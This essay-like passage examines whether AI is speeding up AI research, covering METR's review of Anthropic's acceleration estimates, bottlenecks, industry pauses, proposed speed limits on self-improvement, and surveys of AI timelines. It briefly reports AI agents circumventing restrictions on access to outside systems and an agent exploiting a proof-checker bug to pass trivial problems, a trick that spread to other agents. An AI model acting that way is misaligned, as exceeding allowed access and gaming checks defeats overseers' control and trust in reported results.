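The public part of the evidence is a series of test scores, which Anthropic combines into one index, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against time and found that the slope was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

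According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published for Haiku 5.5 because of newer models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees could use it.

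METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which would have been the simplest explanation for the change. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic staff member told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. METR thought that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up, but this estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

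At the time, AI was mainly helping researchers rather than replacing them, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. METR did not expect a shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas to prevent further progress in the following 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

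### Twelve times faster at a desk

In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average in October, about double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but a twelvefold gain for individuals would be consistent with a twofold gain for the company.

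Suppose that 55% of the time it takes to produce a better model goes into work that AI makes 12 times faster, and that the remaining 45%, such as waiting for a training run, takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{0.55/12 + 0.45} \approx 2.0$$

A sixfold gain would have made the company about 1.85 times as fast, so doubling everyone's gain from sixfold to twelvefold would have made it less than a tenth faster. Even infinitely fast work on the 55% would make the company only 2.2 times as fast. The 55% is an invented figure, and a real company would rearrange its work to wait less. But the example shows why bottlenecks matter so much to any forecast. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of them from the public version.

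### What the public cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on missing material, but it concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

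ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the response of Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

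The argument about the roadmap is reasonable, but it leaves a company to decide what the public may know about a risk the company creates. It helps that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but METR is only one group, and its members disagreed about what the evidence meant.

### Less than two, or about two

Anthropic's August statement and METR's November finding differ less than the headlines about them did. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the August report was just below 2. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private numbers that one of the indicators was 1.97. Describing that number as "less than 2" was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

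In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

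The dates also differ. Anthropic was writing about the models it had in the summer, while METR's headline estimate is for October, after two more internal models had finished training.

The threshold concerns only the speedup due to AI, whereas METR's twofold figure includes every cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Someone could therefore accept all of METR's central estimates and still conclude that AI alone had not quite doubled the pace.

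Five days after METR's report, Anthropic changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment of 10 November to the company's share prospectus, in which Anthropic states that it has met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In a document dated one day earlier, the company had written that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading. But the later determination rests partly on a forecast, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

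### Doubts about the curve

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the test scores differently. Mythos, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that, allowing for such a jump, the slope afterwards is only about 1.4 times the old one. Todd had raised the same possibility in May in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when Mythos was still a single data point, but he thought it was too early to tell.

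The later models count somewhat against this reading. Zvi concedes that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. METR concluded more cautiously that these models made a lasting change more plausible. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the curve was never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may well be true, but readers would have to discount Ord's criticism of the published curve because of evidence they can't see.

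A more basic problem is that a point on the index has no natural size. To draw a straight line through the scores, METR has to assume how task difficulty is distributed, just as Chalmers had to assume a scale on which one system is 10% more intelligent than another. According to Brinsa, other assumptions give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. The published confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of assumption or of which models to include.

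The comparison could also mislead if Anthropic was unusually slow in the years before October 2025, because an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration. Its speed-up does look smaller when compared with other companies' models. METR thinks that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was persuaded.

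AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability from 2023 onwards and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The change seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People invented that method, and it could have raised the pace without any feedback loop. Epoch AI found that two straight lines with a break between them described the data best. A feedback loop should produce a curve that keeps getting steeper, though the two patterns would be hard to tell apart over a few years.

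Finally, all these scores come from tasks that a program or an expert can easily grade, and progress on vaguer work may have sped up less. But test scores can also understate the speedup. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic's mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI began in the same period to help with problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

On balance, the evidence suggests that progress at Anthropic has sped up and that AI is a large part of the cause. The twofold estimate is much less certain, and the true figure could plausibly be 1.4 times.

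### Why a doubled pace does not decide the matter

If AI has doubled the pace of research, the pace will keep doubling only if $a$ is larger than $b$. Two years of progress could then soon fit into six months, and later into three. A single year of faster progress can't show that $a$ is larger.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, and AI suddenly quadruples the amount of research. The growth rate doubles, because $4^{0.5} = 2$. If research then stays at its new level, improvements get harder to find, and the growth rate returns to its original value by the time software has doubled twice. The faster growth lasts only if each improvement brings in enough extra research to offset the added difficulty, and growth accelerates only if the extra research more than offsets it. In the first year, a temporary boost would look much like the start of an explosion.

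The difference would also be hard to see for some time afterwards. In the example with $a - b = 0.2$, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a change of that size would be too small to detect. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which is what an explosion would require, but the public can't examine that evidence.

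### The data that would settle it

To estimate $a$ and $b$ properly, a researcher would need several years of records from at least one laboratory. The records would have to show the number of human researchers, the computing power that AI agents use for research, the computing power used for experiments, and the resulting gains in software. The most useful measure of those gains is probably how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, since that is what $S$ stands for. Anthropic showed much of this material to METR but not to the public.

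Experiments would give even better evidence. A company could give similar teams different amounts of AI help, or halve one team's supply of chips and see whether more AI labour makes up for the loss. If it does, AI labour can substitute for computing power, at least on that scale. No company has published such a trial, and a company racing its competitors has little incentive to slow some of its own teams.

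Comparisons between companies would help to separate an industry-wide change from one firm catching up. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published the history of its models' *perplexity* in November, asked other companies to do the same and proposed the figure as a measure of pace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 8, the model is as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is continuous and harder to saturate than a set of puzzles, but companies' figures would be comparable only if they used the same test text and divided it into tokens in the same way. Perplexity also reflects only the initial training on text, not what models learn later by trial and error.

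Without any of these, people will have to watch the pace of progress. If it climbs to three and then four times the old rate while staff numbers and computing power grow no faster than before, that will be strong evidence that $a$ is larger than $b$. If AI takes over most of the research and the pace stays near twice the old rate or falls back, then either ideas are getting harder to find as fast as the number of researchers grows, or a shortage of chips is slowing the research.

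## Material and social limits on the speed of change

Futurists often used the word "challenges" for both obstacles to machine intelligence, such as a shortage of chips, and problems it might cause, such as mass unemployment. A chip shortage would delay capable machines directly, but mass unemployment would delay them only if people saw it coming and decided to slow down.

### Seven possible bottlenecks

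Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list seven things that could slow progress from AGI to superintelligence and suggest what might counter each one.

| Bottleneck | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Developers run out of good training data | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate themselves |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Earnings from AI, more efficient programs, large building projects |
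| Today's neural networks turn out to be insufficient | Research into new methods, with help from AI |
| Research gets harder | Many more artificial researchers, with better hypotheses |
| Machines can't form new concepts | Large groups of machines, or learning by direct contact with the world |
| Nobody can grade superhuman work fast enough | AI that writes the tests and helps people to mark them |
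| People deliberately slow development | Commercial and military competition |

They don't know which of these obstacles would stop progress for years and which would only slow it. They seem least worried about research getting harder. Chipmakers took four decades to increase their research effort eighteenfold, and training a human researcher takes years, but a company could start 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by reassigning chips from other work.

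It could also wait for computing to become more plentiful. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, an eighteenfold increase takes about 15 months. If budgets stop rising, it takes about 23 months. Both are short compared with four decades, though the comparison covers only the thinking part of research.

Present methods might also fail for reasons that more chips wouldn't fix. Language models make things up partly because their training text doesn't mark how uncertain each statement is. They also learn about decisions from accounts of what people did, which doesn't reliably teach them what their own actions will cause. Newer models have improved on such problems, so it is unclear whether any of these problems is a permanent barrier.

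### Data, money, chips and electricity

Models are growing faster than the supply of new text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of it within this decade. A model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output stops improving and can get worse. Developers can do better by having the model use extra computing power on a problem, then training the next model on the best answers. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in a similar way, by searching for better moves than its network first suggested and then learning from them. The method needs some way to tell good answers from bad ones, which is easy in chess but hard in a field such as diplomacy.

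In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before it meets limits on electricity and other inputs. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth they report, it would reach those limits around 2031. Chip production, scarce data or delays in moving signals through the hardware could stop further growth even if more electricity were available.

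MacAskill and Moorhouse take the physical limits seriously but still expect effective training compute, which counts gains from better algorithms, to grow ten-million-fold in a decade, or about fivefold a year. The tenfold annual rate that Genewein and colleagues use would give ten-billion-fold growth over the same period.

xAI's Colossus 2, the biggest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A large nuclear reactor produces about that much. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) gives an idea of the demand for chips, although revenue doesn't show how many chips were sold.

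Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of it is for AI. But if the total grew 2.5-fold each year, as spending on AI hardware has in the past, it would pass $11 trillion in three years, more than a third of annual US output. If it kept growing at 77% a year, it would reach about $4 trillion in that time, which is still hard to imagine without very large earnings from AI.

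Buying more chips doesn't guarantee a proportional gain in useful computing. As models get larger, processors spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or other processors. Genewein and colleagues expect diminishing returns unless engineers develop new kinds of hardware or faster connections.

### Experiments and marking

Some research has to wait for physical experiments, as Kelly argued. Genewein and colleagues think this could matter for intelligence itself, because machines may need to form new concepts from direct observation. They think it highly improbable that a modern model would arrive at general relativity if its training text were as long as today's but contained only science from before Newton.

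A model's failure to derive relativity from pre-Newtonian science wouldn't reveal a defect peculiar to machines, because people who knew only that science couldn't have done it either. The failure suggests that a superintelligence would need new observations for some discoveries, and that progress in those fields would depend on the speed of experiments.

Evaluation is a more immediate problem. Developers improve a model by scoring its work, and they need another way to do this once the work is beyond human experts. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that allowed agents to replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents, but some protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

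If a company had used those scores for training, the next model would have learned to exploit the checker instead of doing better mathematics. A self-improvement loop could stall this way even with plenty of chips. Mathematics is one of the easier cases because a proof checker can be fixed, while nobody has an equivalent program for judging a business strategy.

### Adoption

The share of American firms that tell the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by about early 2031, though technologies often spread faster after a slow start.

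Large companies are further ahead. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The Census survey may count a bakery that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot as an AI user, whereas McKinsey's asks about reorganising work on a larger scale. Both surveys fit the view in *AI as Normal Technology* that people and organisations change more slowly than software, but they don't show how much faster adoption would be if the software could do a whole job.

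### A century of inventions in a year

Solomonoff expected the last stage of his forecast to bring a scientific community 100 times the size of the one in 1985. The previous hundred years had produced relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, fission power, lasers and digital computers, and he thought a person might need years to understand any one of them. He asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year.

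The picture assumes that 100 times as many researchers make discoveries 100 times as fast, and that factories can build rockets as quickly as physicists can think of them. If researchers duplicate one another's work, the gain is smaller. For example, if the pace of discovery is proportional to research effort raised to the power 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research raises the pace only tenfold ($100^{0.5} = 10$). The century of inventions then takes a decade, ignoring how much harder later inventions are to find.

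Solomonoff thought that even slow change had gone badly. People had decades to think about nuclear energy and still spent enormous sums on weapons that brought no security and on power stations that cost far more than expected. He suggested two ways intelligent machines could help.

The first was to have them explain each new technology in terms people can understand. If they couldn't, he thought people would be foolish to use it. This is sensible advice, but a company or an army that adopts the technology without understanding it may gain an advantage over one that waits for the explanation.

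His other remedy was to have machines predict the results of social decisions. He listed five limits on such predictions:

- a better model might always exist;
- computing power is finite;
- publishing a prediction can change the outcome;
- quantum mechanics makes some events unpredictable;
- people can bias the answer through the data they supply or the way they put the question.

Publishing a forecast can change whether it comes true. If a machine forecasts a traffic jam on a bridge, drivers may avoid the bridge and prevent the jam. In other cases, any one of several forecasts could come true if published, perhaps one in which many people get hurt or one in which nobody does. A machine that chooses which to publish is then influencing the outcome as well as predicting it. Solomonoff proposed giving the machine ethical guidelines or letting a human decide what to publish, but he was not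 sure people would use even good predictions wisely.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, with mathematics and computer science well ahead of particle physics and drug development. To show the effect on politics, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

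The same problem would arise if technology kept its historical pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, because people would have a tenth of the time to think about each invention.

Superintelligent advisers could help people decide faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some dangers may come before anyone has advisers they can trust. Some agreements also have to be made early, because a government is more likely to promise to share power when it doesn't yet know whether it will be the strongest. They recommend spreading data centres across several democratic countries, building AI tools for public decisions and starting work now on rules for resources in space and the rights of digital beings.

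Institutions sometimes act quickly, as when regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within about a year of the outbreak. But nearly every government was concentrating on that one emergency, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many at once.

### Obstacles to governing the transition

In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), on his blog dw2, the futurist David Wood warns that the few people who own near-AGI systems could become too powerful for anyone else to control. Once machines can do almost every job, most people would lose the economic value that now gives them some bargaining power. He thinks this could end badly even if the owners aren't wicked, because fear of one another could lead them to put their own security first. He therefore thinks a remedy has to be in place before machines reach that point.

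Jerome Glenn makes a similar case for acting early in his book *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He directs the Millennium Project, a network of futurists with 70 local groups around the world. He complains that discussions of AGI keep turning into discussions of today's AI, so governments put off the harder subject for months or years.

The book draws on 22 questions that the project put to 55 experts and public figures from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. It also uses a *Real-Time Delphi* survey about ways to govern AGI, in which participants see one another's answers online and can revise their own. Wood, who helped to write the questions and conducted some of the interviews, reports on dw2 that 229 people gave at least one answer. They came from the project's own community, so the survey is better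 for collecting proposals than for measuring what experts in general believe. Wood says many of the proposals contradict one another. Wood (2026) reports in *AGI and Social Coherence* that the project has since opened another survey, about how AGI could strengthen social cohesion by 2035.

Wood blames human nature for much of the difficulty. People judge too quickly, stay loyal to their own group, overestimate what they know, tolerate falsehoods, chase short-term rewards and assume that the outcome is already fixed. These tendencies make AI harder to govern but do not slow its development, and the taste for short-term rewards probably speeds it up.

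Wood used to focus on governing AGI as it arrived, but he now prioritizes a worldwide pause until people can be confident that AGI will be beneficial. In August 2025 he roughly guessed that the chance of a pause was about two-thirds. One reader replied that it was 1%. Wood is hopeful because research on nuclear winter helped change the minds of American and Soviet leaders in the 1980s. He also points out that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which gives governments a place to apply controls.

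### The pauses of 2026

Part of what Wood wanted has happened since, though on a much smaller scale. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the technical means to slow everyone together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those means, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

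In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White reports that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got around restrictions on their access to outside computer systems. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November,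 so at least some of the training and evaluation had presumably resumed by then.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and be more confident that it would behave as intended. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller experiments continued, and the company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

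Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify any of this, because they never saw the original starting date and won't see the new one. Meanwhile, Anthropic's products came out as usual. The objection is fair, but in its October share prospectus the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts this as evidence that the company did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

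### What governments have done

The American government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, and officials met them on 3 December to agree on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the main deadlines. By the end of December, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to have met.

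President Trump has also promised not to hold the industry back, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). None of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models.

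The companies' own proposals would go further. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside each company. It would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and let the authorities pace development more generally. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate, starting with proof that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

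### Which limits reach the laboratory

A limit can delay the effects of AI by decades and leave the research untouched.

| Limit | Effect on AI research | Effect on the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Too few chips or too little electricity | Slows it directly | Slows adoption too |
| Slow physical experiments | Slows chip-making and robotics most | Slows medicine, energy and manufacturing |
| Retraining staff and reorganising firms | Slows it only if income suffers | Slows adoption directly |
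| A wait before public release | Little or none | Delays each new model |
| A wait before training, or before using a model for research | Slows it directly | Delays later models |

Anthropic's staff used new models before the public could. A hospital that takes five years to adopt AI therefore doesn't delay the next model, unless the lost sales leave the developer short of money for chips. That could happen if the share of firms that see AI affect their profits stays at 37% for several years, because investors may then stop paying for ever-larger data centres. Spending is still rising steeply.

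Rules about public release also don't restrict work inside the laboratory. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that capabilities keep growing while a finished model waits for permission, whereas limits on computing power or automated research do slow that growth. Release rules may slow a company's rivals more than the company itself. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American work.

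The proposed speed limit is different because it applies to the feedback loop itself. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, and it wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even a short fixed wait can prevent an intelligence explosion from becoming infinitely fast.

Take Yudkowsky's example, in which the first doubling of speed takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Suppose each doubling requires a new model and developers must wait $w$ months before using it. Ten doublings then take

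$$T = \sum_{n=0}^{9}\left(\frac{24}{2^n} + w\right) \approx 48 + 10w$$

months. With no wait, the total is 48 months, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and infinitely many more would fit into the next day and a half. With a wait of two months, the total is 68 months, and no doubling can ever take less than two months. Growth can never exceed six doublings a year.

Six doublings are still a 64-fold increase, so the rule would turn an explosion into very fast exponential growth. In practice it might slow progress less than that, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait and each new model could bring a larger improvement. Anthropic's version exempts safety work, and the company decides for itself which projects count. Physical steps of fixed length have the same effect as the legal wait and are harder to get around. If every round of improvement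 needs new chips that take months to make, each round will take at least that long.

A country that adopts such a rule also has to consider its rivals. Genewein and colleagues suggest that competition between states favours the first to adopt powerful technology, which could override any wish to slow down. According to ChinaTalk, the United States could exercise more restraint than people assume. China is short of chips, and each further step in AI capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up a large share of its computing power would set an American company back less than one might expect.

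The amount of restraint needed depends on how long safety research will take. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a full pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

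Anthropic's six-week delay equals about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the lead over China. A slowdown that used up the entire lead would last about half a year, or perhaps somewhat longer if Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less American work to learn from. If Lifland is right that a slowdown needs to last years, only an international agreement could make that possible.

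## What surveys and forecasters say about the timing

Most surveys of AI researchers ask only when AI will reach the human level, but a few also ask how long machines will then take to surpass it.

### Surveys that asked about both steps

In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference for researchers who wanted to build general AI, and published the results in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). They asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing a third-grade school exam, passing the Turing test, doing Nobel-quality scientific work, and surpassing people altogether. For each milestone, respondents gave the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching it, as well as earlier years for lower probabilities and later years for higher ones.

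The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the school exam, 2040 for the Turing test, and 2045 for both Nobel-quality work and superhuman AI. The typical respondent therefore expected little or no delay between a machine that equals the best scientists and one that surpasses everyone. But the sample was small and unusually hopeful, as it consisted of 21 people who had travelled to a conference on AGI.

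Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people and got 170 replies. The invitees were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

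Müller and Bostrom then asked respondents how likely it was that, once such a machine existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. Among the most-cited researchers, they were 5% and 50%.

These pairs of numbers give a rough length for the takeoff. If the chance is the same every year, 10% in two years means about 5% a year, or 79% over thirty years. That fits the 75% people gave fairly well. At a constant yearly rate, the chance would reach 50% between 13 and 15 years after human-level AI, or between 27 and 30 years after it using the most-cited researchers' answers. By either estimate, the typical expert of 2013 expected a takeoff much closer to Solomonoff's 21 years than to Vinge's month or two.

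AI Impacts has asked similar questions of people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016, the 352 who answered gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching the human level, and a 50% chance within thirty. In 2022, the 738 who answered gave 10% and 60%. The thirty-year figures may be lower than Müller and Bostrom's 75% because "all professions" is a stricter condition than "most".

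The AI Impacts surveys also included a question about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, long before anyone could measure whether AI was speeding up AI research, about half the AI researchers who responded thought this argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

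### What the wording does

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median in 2022 was 2060. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the median answer was 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues at RAND explain the 69-year gap by saying that the question about occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions, so the gap is better evidence of inconsistent answers than of a delay in deployment. Perhaps people think of things computers already do when asked about "every task", but of a particular surgeon or plumber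 when asked about "every occupation".

Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. The second group's answers tend to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, about as much as the estimate changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But AI Impacts used the same mixture of wordings in both years, so wording can't explain that change.

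Forecasts also depend on who answers. In the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia expected human-level AI in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74, although both groups had published at the same conferences and read the same question. Nobody has a convincing explanation for the gap, but its size suggests that most respondents were not working from a shared body of evidence.

### How past forecasts turned out

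*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarises an earlier study of 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. The predicted dates varied widely and did not converge over time. Experts' dates looked no different from non-experts', and more than a third of all forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years from the time of writing.

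This fits research on expertise. People become good at judging things when they make many similar judgements and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts when AGI will arrive makes one judgement and waits decades for the result, and knowing how to build a neural network is a different skill from making that prediction.

Armstrong and colleagues also examined five famous predictions in detail. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting was wildly wrong, although it came from leading experts with a definite plan and would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised the field, was right about many of its difficulties. Volunteers who checked Kurzweil's predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* found them surprisingly good, but he had rated his own accuracy far too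 generously. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that experts are overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

Muehlhauser (2016) traced the best-known early AI predictions to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, to test the common view that AI researchers always promise too much. He found real hype between 1956 and 1973, but also found that later writers had often exaggerated it. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face.

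In one of the most quoted early forecasts, *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky had said a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, reach genius level a few months later, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Minsky said the reporter had made it up, and his denial is easy to believe because the article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". In 1977, McCarthy more cautiously guessed anything from five to 500 years.

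Muehlhauser also reports a 1972 survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% answered within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Nearly three-fifths therefore expected it by 2022, which was too early, but a large minority correctly expected a longer wait, even near the height of enthusiasm about AI.

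The statistics on old forecasts also have a selection problem. About 70% of the forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined come from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who talk to one another tend to give similar dates, so the collection contains far fewer independent opinions than forecasters.

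Decades of failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates. But they don't show whether today's forecasts are too early or too late, because the record of failures would be the same whether AGI was two years away or fifty.

### Panels and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute defined AGI as a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it arrives by then, the median predicted year is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions.

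The 2050 median is conditional on an outcome the experts considered 80% likely. They therefore gave roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050, and their unconditional median is later. The Institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

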